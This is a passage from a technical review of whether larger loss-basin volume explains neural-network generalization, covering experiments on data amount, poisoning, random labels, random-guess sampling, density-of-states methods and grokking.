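Fan and colleagues tested the effect of extra examples with correct labels. They trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured every network's volume using the loss on the same small dataset, which in one experiment was 60 MNIST images. Networks trained on only those 60 images scored 67.5% on the test set, and networks trained on all 60,000 scored 97.7%. Both kinds fit the 60 images, but the networks trained on only those images had much larger volumes.

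This result supports the volume hypothesis's claim that training favours larger basins, but contradicts its claim that larger basins generalize better. Training on 60 images found the larger basin, which generalized worse by 30 percentage points. Fan and colleagues conclude that good solutions already exist in the loss landscape of a small dataset, but their basins are too small for training to find. More data shrinks the large, bad basins until the good ones are the largest.

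On MNIST and CIFAR-10, at every dataset size tested, networks trained on a given dataset had larger volumes on it than networks trained on more data. Results were similar on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

The longest sampled radius, r_max, measured on each network's own training set, followed the power law r_max ∝ D^α over three orders of magnitude in the number of training examples D. The table gives some of the fitted exponents α. Fully connected networks connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer, while convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image.

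| Data and network | α | Radius left after 1,000 times more data | Test accuracy with 0.1% and 100% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.085 | 55% | 70.5%, 99.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | −0.145 | 37% | 68.1%, 97.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected, AdamW | −0.184 | 28% | 67.5%, 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.234 | 20% | 23.0%, 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.339 | 10% | 19.7%, 52.8% |
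| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.375 | 8% | 63.9%, 88.2% |

The third column follows from α. Unless a row says otherwise, the optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Fan and colleagues also list an exponent for SVHN, but that row repeats the exponent and accuracies for Fashion-MNIST, so it is probably a copying error.

For a given dataset, the basins of networks that generalize better tend to shrink more slowly as the data grows. Fan and colleagues suggest that a good architecture makes the loss on a small dataset more representative of the loss on all possible data, so adding examples changes the landscape less. The convolutional networks fit this explanation. The evidence from optimizers is weaker, because SGD and AdamW differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

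The exponents depend on how the experiment is done. For the fully connected MNIST network, training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) changed α from −0.184 to −0.212, and lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed it to −0.265. The threshold would not affect the exponent if every basin were quadratic with zero loss at the anchor, so the power law describes distances to a particular threshold rather than the curvature at the solutions.

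Fan and colleagues also found that a fixed network's volume usually shrank when they added examples to the dataset used to measure it. If the loss were summed over examples, the volume could never grow, because no example can lower the sum. It can grow when the loss is averaged. For example, a point in parameter space with an average loss of 0.15 on ten examples lies outside the region at a threshold of 0.1. Adding ten examples on which its average loss is 0.01 lowers the overall average to 0.08, which puts the point inside. Fan and colleagues found such growth in networks trained on data in which some classes were much more common than others. These networks had larger volumes on the full, unbalanced dataset than on a smaller, balanced one.

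The exceptions were the two-spirals problem and arithmetic modulo 97, where training on larger datasets sometimes found the smaller basins, perhaps because these are very numerous. Neither task showed any sign of a power law. In both, larger volume was associated with better generalization, but training did not find the largest basins. For both parts of the hypothesis, these results were the opposite of those on the image data.

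### Larger volumes when the data stays the same

The relation between volume and generalization looks different when researchers keep the dataset fixed and change the training method. Fan and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights, gave larger volumes and modestly better test accuracy than AdamW alone. On MNIST, small batches also gave larger volumes and better accuracy than large ones.

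The relation between volume and accuracy was noisier among networks that differed only in their initial weights. Fan and colleagues trained 50 such networks on each of four fixed datasets. Two had 1,000 and 11,000 MNIST images, and the other two had 50 and 800 points from the two-spirals problem. How well volume predicted accuracy depended on the problem and the amount of data. Volume predicted accuracy best when the dataset was large enough to represent the problem but small enough for the networks to differ in accuracy.

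So volume and accuracy tend to rise together when the training method varies, but move in opposite directions when the amount of image data varies. A study that pooled networks trained on different amounts of data could find a positive or negative correlation, depending on which source of variation had the larger effect.

However, SAM can lead to sharper minima when sharpness is measured at the solution itself. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM, starting from the same ten sets of initial weights. SAM raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4%. It also doubled relative flatness, which combines curvature with the size of the weights and, despite its name, is higher for sharper minima. Adding data augmentation, which trains on randomly rotated and cropped images,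 raised accuracy to 90.8% and relative flatness from 35 to about 5,000.

This is good evidence that better networks can be sharper by this measure, but not that they have smaller volumes. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero when a network is very confident. For two classes, the curvature with respect to the difference in scores is p(1−p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. It is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. The unregularized network fit the training images perfectly, while the one with augmentation and SAM reached about 98% accuracy on them. Some of the difference in sharpness may therefore reflect how closely each network fits the data. Fan and colleagues measured how far the weights could move before the loss reached 0.1, which depends less on the curvature at the starting point.

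### Shrinking volume during grokking

If solutions that generalize had larger basins, one might expect a network's basin volume to increase during grokking. In one picture, training moves through many small basins of memorizing solutions until it reaches a rare, large basin of solutions that generalize.

Fan and colleagues found the opposite in small networks trained on about a third of all possible problems in arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the volume shrank. The volume fell steadily even while test accuracy was on its initial plateau. The results were similar with 30% and 31% of the data, where grokking took longer. On MNIST, however, much longer training barely changed either volume or test accuracy.

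The steady decline fits earlier findings that networks build a general solution gradually during the plateau. Fan and colleagues suggest that training finds the memorizing solution first because it is larger, then descends into a narrow valley that generalizes. They argue that the final network can be simple without being flat, and cite compression experiments in which complexity falls during grokking.

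However, their estimator could show a decrease even if the true volume grew, because a few steep directions strongly affect the radius measured along a random one. Suppose a basin in 10,000 dimensions starts as a ball of radius 1, and training makes 100 of its radii ten times shorter and the other 9,900 radii 20% longer. The true volume grows by 684 orders of magnitude. But the estimate from a typical random ray falls by about 1,140 orders of magnitude, and even the estimate from the longest of 500 rays falls by roughly 600.

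A network could plausibly change in this way during grokking if it began to rely on a few sensitive combinations of weights and stopped using many others. EleutherAI's later study of modular addition also found that volumes generally fell during training, but it doesn't rule out this possibility because it too sampled directions uniformly. The measurements show that typical random changes to the weights do more damage after grokking, but they don't establish that the generalizing solution occupies less volume.

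### What else poisoning changes

Poisoning makes a network generalize badly, but it also gives it more to learn, because the network must fit its training set and also give wrong answers on the poison set. This extra requirement might shrink the network's volume whether or not it harmed generalization. Fan and colleagues found that networks that had to fit extra examples with correct labels also had smaller volumes, which suggests that the extra requirement does shrink volume.

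The extra examples can affect the measured region only by changing where training ends, because the loss used to measure it includes only the original training examples. Ending in a different place could shorten the radii in at least two ways.

The extra examples might push the anchor away from the middle of its basin. Suppose the basin is a ball of radius 1 in 269,722 dimensions, and the anchor lies at a distance d from its centre. Almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line from the anchor to the centre, so a typical radius is

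$$r\approx\sqrt{1-d^2}$$

At d = 0.4, the typical radius is 0.917, which lowers the volume estimate by about 10,200 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the minimum gap that Huang and colleagues report. The true volume of the star domain hasn't changed, because a straight line from any point in a ball can reach every other point without leaving the ball. A normal and a poisoned network could therefore lie in the same basin and still have volume estimates that differ by 10,000 orders of magnitude.

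The same effect may favour networks trained only on the small dataset used for measurement, because fitting additional examples could move the other networks off-centre. A fairer comparison would continue training all the networks on the small dataset before measuring them. The exceptions in modular arithmetic and the two-spirals problem show that this advantage, if it exists, doesn't always determine the ranking.

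Alternatively, the extra examples might require a function that is more sensitive to its weights. The number of extra examples is not enough to explain this. For a network that fits its data exactly under a squared loss, a typical ray's length depends on the trace of the Hessian. With an average loss, that trace is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|g_i|^2$$

where g_i is the gradient of the network's output on example i. Doubling the number of examples therefore leaves typical rays equally long, unless the new examples have larger gradients or fitting them makes the gradients larger. More examples can still reduce the true volume by removing flat directions, but random rays mostly miss that effect.

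Mason-Williams and colleagues tested how the shape of the decision boundary affects sharpness when generalization stays perfect. They trained small networks to separate 100 points on two concentric circles, with 100 different sets of initial weights. As they moved the circles closer together, the trained networks became sharper by two measures designed not to change when layers are rescaled. Every network still classified all the training and test points correctly, so the narrower gap between the classes produced sharper minima without any memorization.

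This may be compatible with Huang and colleagues' ring experiment, in which narrowing the gap made training miss the circular boundary. The volume hypothesis only concerns which of several solutions to the same problem training is likely to find. Huang and colleagues' arrangement allowed another boundary that kept a wide margin from most points. If the two-circle problem had no flatter solution, training could find the circular boundary even though it was sharp.

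Mason-Williams and colleagues also randomized some of the labels, and the resulting networks generalized badly. Measured by relative flatness, these networks were orders of magnitude sharper than those trained on closely spaced circles. They needed up to 20,000 epochs to fit the data, compared with 300. So memorizing wrong labels seems to have a much larger effect than narrowing the gap between the circles, at least on this small problem.

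Fan and colleagues likewise suggest that a small amount of poison shrinks volume more than the same amount of correct data. This comparison is the best evidence that poisoning does more than add examples. It doesn't isolate the effect of generalization, because wrong answers also require a more complicated boundary. It also combines results from two separate experiments, one varying the amount of poison and the other the amount of correct data.

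### Ordinary memorization and random labels

Poisoned networks are a poor stand-in for the most common kind of memorization, in which a network has too few examples to learn the general pattern. The networks trained on 60 digits, for example, fit their data and generalize badly, but their measured volumes are large. Poisoned networks, which generalize badly because of wrong labels, have small volumes.

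Random labels avoid one weakness of poisoning, because the number of examples stays the same. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2018) measured the average distance that weights could move in random directions before the loss changed by 0.05. On MNIST, the distance was 45.4 with the true labels and 6.9 with random ones. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding distances were 17.0 and 5.7. In a network with a million parameters, the roughly threefold difference in radius on CIFAR-10 would correspond to a difference of about 475,000 orders of magnitude in volume.

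These differences are probably too large to come from random variation between directions. But each network's loss uses the labels it learned, so the networks solve different problems. The measurements show that a network needs more precise weights to memorize random labels than to learn real ones, but not that bad solutions to the problem with real labels have small volumes, as the volume hypothesis requires.

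Other measures of sharpness give similar results for random labels. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) compared networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true and random labels. At the same expected sharpness, the random-label networks had higher complexity than the true-label networks, and the gap grew with the size of the training set. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) varied the share of random labels from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and found that networks trained with more random labels tended to be sharper.

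Horoi and colleagues studied how networks return to low loss after a random displacement. Networks that generalized well moved straight back towards their original solution. Networks that generalized worse because they were trained without augmentation or weight decay often moved outward first. A network trained on completely random labels behaved much like these poorer generalizers after small displacements, but moved sideways on its way back after larger ones. This is some evidence that memorizing random labels resembles ordinary poor generalization, but the study compared the paths visually and did not measure volumes.

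Bae and Jeong's experiment with flipped odd and even labels, published in August 2026, provides the most detailed measurements with random labels. They used the same 512 digit images throughout. Local entropy fell more steeply near the solution when more labels were random. They hypothesize that this is due to a mechanism they call constraint crowding, but they haven't tested this directly. Close to a solution, the weights can move in many directions without harming the fit. Further away, each example rules out some of those directions. If the labels are badly mixed, many examples may start to rule out directions at about the same distance, so most of the low-loss volume disappears at once.

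They also trained networks on a naturally easy problem, telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, and a harder one, telling 4 from 9. Local entropy fell faster around the solutions to the harder problem. Networks at a distance of r = 1, weighted towards low loss, classified 89.3% of the training images correctly for 4 and 9, compared with 97.9% for 0 and 1. So low-loss volume can contract faster around a solution because the task is harder, even when every label is correct.

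None of the twelve digit pairs showed the rise in local entropy at intermediate distances that appeared with heavily randomized labels. Bae and Jeong therefore warn that random labels may create a special geometry rather than a more extreme version of a difficult natural problem. Even when the number of examples is fixed, random labels may be no better than poisoned data as a model of ordinary overfitting.

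## Total volume of good and bad solutions: random guessing and density of states

Measuring poisoned or randomly labelled networks one at a time doesn't give the total volume of bad solutions. Methods based on random sampling can estimate it, because they don't divide parameter space into basins at all. They estimate what share of all the parameter settings that fit the training data also generalizes. If μ is a probability distribution over parameter settings, the share with a test accuracy of at least q is

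$$s(q)=\frac{\mu(\text{fits the training data, test accuracy}\ge q)}{\mu(\text{fits the training data})}$$

This definition doesn't require an anchor or boundaries between basins. It counts bent valleys in full, needs no special treatment for reordered copies of a network, and never gives an infinite volume, because the total probability is 1. But we still have to choose μ and decide what counts as fitting the data.

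### Guess-and-check

The simplest method is guess-and-check. We draw all the weights at random, keep the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise discard it and draw again. The networks we keep are a fair sample of all those that fit, so their average test accuracy estimates the accuracy of a typical solution. The method works equally well for any number of parameters.

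Few random guesses succeed. If a network chose between two labels by coin flip, it would fit 16 examples once in 65,536 guesses and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. With ten equally likely classes and 300 examples, the chance would be 10^−300. Real networks don't assign labels independently, so their success rates differ, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

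Chiang and colleagues used this method on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training images. They used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. This network can fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, but the networks they found by guessing had test accuracy comparable to networks trained with SGD.

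This result depends on sorting the networks by training loss before comparing them. Scaling up a correct network's weights lowers its loss, so Chiang and colleagues normalized each layer's weights before computing the loss. They compared guessed and trained networks within the same range of normalized loss. In the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this sorting, because most guessed networks have relatively high losses.

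For larger training sets, they used searches that gradually improve a network without gradients, for example by changing one weight at a time. The networks they found this way also generalized about as well as networks trained with SGD. As the slides acknowledge, this result doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves one network step by step doesn't necessarily find solutions in proportion to their volume.

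### A better initialization for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 2,000 LeNets by SGD and 2,000 by guessing, all of which fit the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, its networks averaged 83.6% on test images, against 82.8% for guessing. From the standard Kaiming initialization, which scales each layer's random weights to suit its number of inputs, they averaged 96.3%. The guessed networks' accuracy hardly changed with the initialization, because rescaling a layer affects a ReLU network's confidence but not its predicted labels.

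The large initial weights had handicapped SGD by producing large scores, which make the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network classifies every example correctly. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin between the two scores has a magnitude of 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20. Training therefore practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training images.

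Peleg and Hein also object to the normalized loss. Chiang and colleagues divide a network's scores by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms, each the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. To measure distance from the decision boundary, we should instead divide by how fast the scores can change as the input moves. A layer can amplify a change by at most its largest singular value, but the Frobenius norm includes all the singular values. For a k-by-k identity matrix, the largest singular value is 1 and the Frobenius norm is √k. In a network with five such layers, increasing k from 10 to 40 would divide the normalized scores by 32, although each layer still passes its input through unchanged.

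The choice of normalization affects conclusions about width. Peleg and Hein devised another normalization, based on the largest gradient of the score difference over the training and test images. Wider guessed networks generalized better within a fixed range of the original normalized loss, but worse within a fixed range of the new one.

Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all the networks that fit the training data, which needs no normalization. As they widened the networks, SGD became more accurate, while the accuracy of guessing and the share of guesses that fit stayed nearly constant. When they added layers, guessing became less accurate, and SGD's accuracy stagnated or fell. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for small training sets.

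When SGD started from a good initialization, the networks it trained generalized better than randomly guessed networks in the same range of loss. The comparison was made after a single epoch, when the trained networks had normalized losses similar to those of the guessed networks.

In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from 500 networks found by guessing. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training improved almost all of them and raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. With 16 images, then, most of the volume that fits the data belongs to mediocre networks, and SGD moves away from them. This is strong evidence against explaining generalization by volume alone, though only for very small training sets.

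### Wang–Landau sampling

Larger training sets require a method that doesn't wait for a lucky guess. Wang–Landau sampling, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy, estimates the density of states. For a network whose weights can only be +1 or −1, the density of states g(A,Q) is the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Pakman and colleagues estimate it with a random walk:

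1. Set ln g to 0 for every pair (A,Q). Set ln f, the amount to add at each visit, to 1, and start an empty histogram of visits.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A,Q)/g(A′,Q′)), and otherwise keep the old weights.
4. For the pair where the walk now is, add ln f to ln g and 1 to the histogram.
5. When the least-visited pair has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, clear the histogram and halve ln f.
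6. Stop when ln f is tiny. Pakman and colleagues stop at 2^−17, after 17 halvings.

If the current estimate is 10^20 networks at one pair and 10^18 at another, the walk always accepts a move from the first to the second but accepts the reverse move only 1% of the time. Once g is correct, this exactly offsets the difference in numbers, so the walk visits every pair equally often, including those that random guessing would practically never reach. The walk determines g only up to a constant factor, which cancels when we compare test accuracies among networks that fit.

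One walk can take extremely long to cover a wide range of accuracies. Replica exchange divides the range into overlapping windows and runs a separate walk in each. Suppose walk 1 is at pair a and walk 2 at pair b, and both pairs lie in both windows. The two walks then swap networks with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g_1(a)\,g_2(b)}{g_1(b)\,g_2(a)}\right)$$

where g₁ and g₂ are their separate estimates. As with the springs, swapping frees walks that get stuck. At the end, the researchers shift the curves of ln g up or down until they match where the windows overlap.

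Continuous weights call for a different kind of move. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, treat the weights as the positions of particles and the training loss as their energy. They then use molecular dynamics, which moves all the particles at once according to the forces on them. For a walk that should visit all values of the loss L equally often, the force is

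$$-\frac{d\ln g}{dL}\,\nabla L$$

The number of networks usually grows steeply with the loss, so this force points toward lower loss, like a step of gradient descent. Its strength depends on the current estimate of g, and it balances the much larger number of networks at higher losses. A smooth estimate of the density replaces the bins so that ln g has a slope.

In both versions, a flat histogram means that the walk has visited every pair of accuracies, but it may still have missed a large, isolated cluster of networks with the same accuracies as those it visited.

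### Random binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman and colleagues used replica exchange on three small convolutional networks with binary weights. The base model has 75,958 weights, a deeper one has 76,282 and a wider one has 151,862. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, divided equally among the ten classes. For the larger training sets, each walk took between 412 million and 969 million steps, and the longest run lasted 645 hours.

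The number of networks that fit every training image falls so quickly on either side of the most common test accuracy that one chosen at random would almost certainly have an accuracy near it. The table compares the most common accuracy with the average accuracy of SGD, in percent. SGD here adjusts a continuous weight that underlies each binary weight.

| Data and model | 30 images: random, SGD | 300 images: random, SGD | 600 images: random, SGD |
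|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 55.9 | 66.6, 78.3 | 75.0, 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 46.2 | 70.5, 77.0 | 72.9, 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 58.0 | 68.7, 83.6 | 77.1, 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 56.3 | 62.1, 69.4 | 67.3, 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 49.9 | 61.5, 67.6 | 65.6, 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 59.0 | 62.0, 76.9 | 68.1, 79.8 |

From 30 to 300 images, the advantage of SGD shrinks in every row. From 300 to 600, it shrinks in three of the six rows and grows by about one percentage point or less in the other three (the deeper model on MNIST and the base and deeper models on Fashion-MNIST). These increases could be noise, since SGD runs vary by several points, but there is little evidence that the advantage keeps shrinking beyond 300 images for these three models.

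The trend also depends on how we measure the advantage. As accuracy approaches 100%, the gap between two methods can't be as large, so the ratio of their error rates is a useful second measure. Pakman and colleagues also trained with the exact gradient over the full training set, which usually did better than SGD. For the base model on MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as this method at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. The ratio also rose for the other two models on MNIST, but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

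### The high-entropy advantage

Yang and colleagues (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, April 2026) found the opposite ranking. They measured entropy, the logarithm of the density of states, for networks of up to about a million parameters on arithmetic, tabular data, image recognition and language modelling. At low training loss, the networks with the highest entropy, which a random choice would almost certainly produce, generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD. The researchers call this the high-entropy advantage.

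They measure volume uniformly inside a box that confines each weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the network's width. At a width of 100, every weight lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The box makes the total volume finite. Weights drawn uniformly from it each have a standard deviation of about 1.15/√W, which is close to the usual scale of initial weights.

The box also affects which networks count as fitting the data. Yang and colleagues select networks by training loss, whereas guess-and-check accepts any network that labels the training data correctly, however small its margins. If weights could grow without limit, scaling them up would give every correct ReLU network a low loss. Inside the box, a low loss requires large margins with limited weights, and such networks may well generalize better. A larger box would admit networks with smaller margins relative to their weights, so this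 advantage could depend on the size of the box.

The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that widening a network helps SGD much more than it helps guessing. In a narrow network, SGD can miss good solutions that exist. Peleg and Hein confirmed this for their narrowest network by training it on 400 images, which gave weights that generalized much better than those SGD found with the small training sets.

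### Whether the amount of data explains the disagreement

Pakman and colleagues propose that these results differ because of the amount of training data. Peleg and Hein used up to 32 examples in most of their experiments and found a large advantage for SGD, while Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and found no advantage. The binary networks lie in between, and the advantage of SGD generally shrinks as their training sets grow.

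Data size plausibly explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a network of only 362 parameters on 250 MNIST images. The networks with the highest entropy scored about 76% on test images, and SGD scored about 68%. With 300 MNIST images, nearly the same amount of data, Pakman and colleagues found that SGD beat random sampling by 6.5 to 14.9 percentage points. Random sampling never overtook SGD in any of their experiments, even with 600 images. Data size may explain why the gap shrinks, but these experiments don't show that more data would reverse it.

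The two MNIST experiments differ in other ways that could matter more. The binary networks have at least 200 times as many weights. They also have to classify every training image correctly, by any margin, whereas Yang and colleagues require a low loss. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the width, the amount of data and the criterion for fitting the data one at a time in the same kind of network.

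The evidence on width is also inconsistent. In the binary networks, random solutions to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were usually better in wider networks, whereas Peleg and Hein had seen almost no change. Peleg and Hein repeated their test with 128 images of the digits 0 and 7 and again found that only SGD benefited from width. Pakman and colleagues think these differences come from the particular networks and datasets.

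### Theorems about random networks that fit the data

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a result similar to Madhow and Wang's: guess-and-check generalizes if a much narrower network, the teacher, could have produced the labels. In their main theorem, each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. Let p̃ be the probability that a random network computes exactly the teacher's function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first guess that fits has an error rate below ε if the number of training examples exceeds

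$$\frac{\ln(1/\tilde p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Guess-and-check would hit the teacher's function after about 1/p̃ guesses on average, and it stops there if not earlier. It therefore chooses among roughly 1/p̃ functions. According to learning theory, the number of examples needed to choose safely grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

The theorem is useful because p̃ is much larger than we would expect from the network's size. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, and the teacher has hidden layers of only 10 neurons. The large network computes the same function as the teacher if 10 neurons in each hidden layer copy the teacher's and give zero weight to the other neurons. This fixes 11,221 of the 1,023,001 weights and biases, and the rest can take any value. With 16 possible values per weight, p̃ is at least 16^−11,221. Guaranteeing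 an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence then takes about 311,000 examples. The same kind of bound would require about 28 million if we counted every weight of the large network.

Giving each neuron its own scaling factor, as many real architectures do, reduces the requirement to about 120,000 examples. A single zero can then switch off an unneeded neuron, so fewer weights have to take particular values. Above that number of examples, the share of bad solutions falls exponentially. With 200,000 examples, at most about 10^−582 of the networks that fit the training data have an error rate above 10%, for all but a similarly tiny fraction of training sets.

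It is not known whether real data has a narrow teacher. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with weights stored in two bits, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the bound would match an error rate of 30% if there were a teacher with an eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. They can't check whether such a teacher exists, because ordinary training may fail to find it. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues, whose weights can't be zero. A version for continuous weights requires the training examples to be at least a minimum distance from the teacher's boundaries. For generic data, such as normally distributed inputs, that distance was so small that the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

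Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that guess-and-check can also fail where gradient descent succeeds. They study matrix factorization, in which a network multiplies several weight matrices to reproduce a partly known matrix. Guess-and-check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider and better as the number of matrices grows.

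A small example suggests why width hurts. Suppose we know that a 2-by-2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 at the bottom left. If the matrix is the product of a column and a row, the missing entry must be 2 × 3/1 = 6. This is the narrowest possible factorization, and every network that fits the three known entries also predicts the fourth correctly. In a very wide factorization with random weights, each entry is a sum of many random terms, and the four entries are almost independent. Fitting three of them then gives practically no information about the fourth. Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is usually close to the product of a single column and row.

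This is consistent with the theorem about narrow teachers, because that bound also gets worse with width and eventually guarantees nothing for a fixed number of examples. But the failure in matrix factorization may not carry over to image classifiers. Even in a very wide random network, similar images produce correlated outputs, so fitting one image still gives information about others like it.

### Grokking as an increase in entropy

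The 2025 paper *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* applies the molecular-dynamics method to transformers that learn arithmetic, and compares grokking to the formation of glass. If a liquid cools too quickly, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement that isn't the most stable one, then rearrange very slowly. In this account, gradient-based training lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck among memorizing solutions, and it generalizes later by drifting slowly towards solutions with higher entropy. The measurements showed no entropy barrier between memorizing and generalizing solutions, meaning that training doesn't have to cross a range of test accuracies that unusually few networks have.

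Yet Fan and colleagues found that local volume shrinks during grokking. Both results can be right, because entropy measures the total volume of all networks with a given training loss and test accuracy, while local volume measures the region around a single network. If the generalizing regions are smaller but far more numerous, as Fan and colleagues suggested for modular arithmetic, total volume can grow while local volume shrinks. The density of states accounts for the number of minima, which Fan and colleagues' method couldn't measure.

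The two studies used different networks and different measures, so the entropy results don't confirm this explanation for the networks that Fan and colleagues trained. Their random rays could also have missed growth in the flat directions. Measuring both quantities in the same networks would show which explanation is right.

### A volume ratio and a density ratio

Even perfect estimates of the total volumes aren't enough to predict which solutions training finds. In Scherlis and Belrose's formula, the odds of ending in one region rather than another are a volume ratio times a density ratio. The density ratio compares how much training has raised the average probability density in each region. Guess-and-check and the density of states estimate the volume ratio but not the density ratio, which depends on the training method. For example, if 1% of the networks that fit the training data were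 good but half of all training runs ended at a good one, the volume ratio of good to bad would be 1 to 99 and the density ratio 99 to 1.

Gradient flow on a quadratic loss shows how large the density ratio can be. Let L = ½Σλ_iθ_i² and start from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. After time t, the flow has changed the density at a point θ by the factor

$$f_t(\theta)=\exp\Big(t\sum_i\lambda_i-\sum_i\frac{\theta_i^2\,(e^{2\lambda_i t}-1)}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

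In the earlier example of a bowl with curvatures 1 and 0.01, with σ = 10, the points (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of 0.005 and nearly the same initial density. If training sampled by volume, it would be about equally likely to end near either. But at t = 10, the density at the second point is about 10^10,500 times as high as at the first, because the flow has narrowed the distribution along the steep coordinate to a tiny fraction of its original width.

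The volumes of whole basins can be just as misleading. Suppose a loss in 1,000 dimensions has two funnels that are mirror images of each other except near the bottom, where one has a curvature of 1 in every direction and the other has a curvature of 100. At a low enough threshold, the flatter bottom has 10^1000 times the volume of the sharper one. But if the initial distribution is symmetric too, gradient flow ends in each funnel half the time. The density in the flatter bottom is therefore 10^−1000 times the density in the sharper one, which exactly cancels the volume ratio.

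Something similar happens in the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues. With 30 MNIST images, a random solution for the base model almost certainly has a test accuracy close to 28.5%, while SGD averages 55.9% with a standard deviation of about five points. If A contains the fitting networks with test accuracy above 45% and B those below 40%, B has overwhelmingly more volume, but training usually ends in A. The density ratio must therefore outweigh the volume ratio. Pakman and colleagues can't determine by how much, because they estimated the density of states only in a window ten percentage points wide around the most common accuracy, which excludes SGD's solutions.

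A smaller accuracy gap doesn't necessarily mean that SGD is closer to sampling by volume. Pakman and colleagues found that the curve of ln g gets sharper around its peak as the training set grows. If the curve were a parabola, the logarithm of the ratio of the volume at the peak to the volume at SGD's typical accuracy would be proportional to the curve's curvature times the square of the gap. For the base model on MNIST, the gap falls from 27.4 points at 30 images to 6.7 at 600, so its square shrinks by a factor of about 17. If the curvature grows more than 17-fold over the same range, SGD's solutions are a smaller share of the networks that fit the training data at 600 images than at 30.
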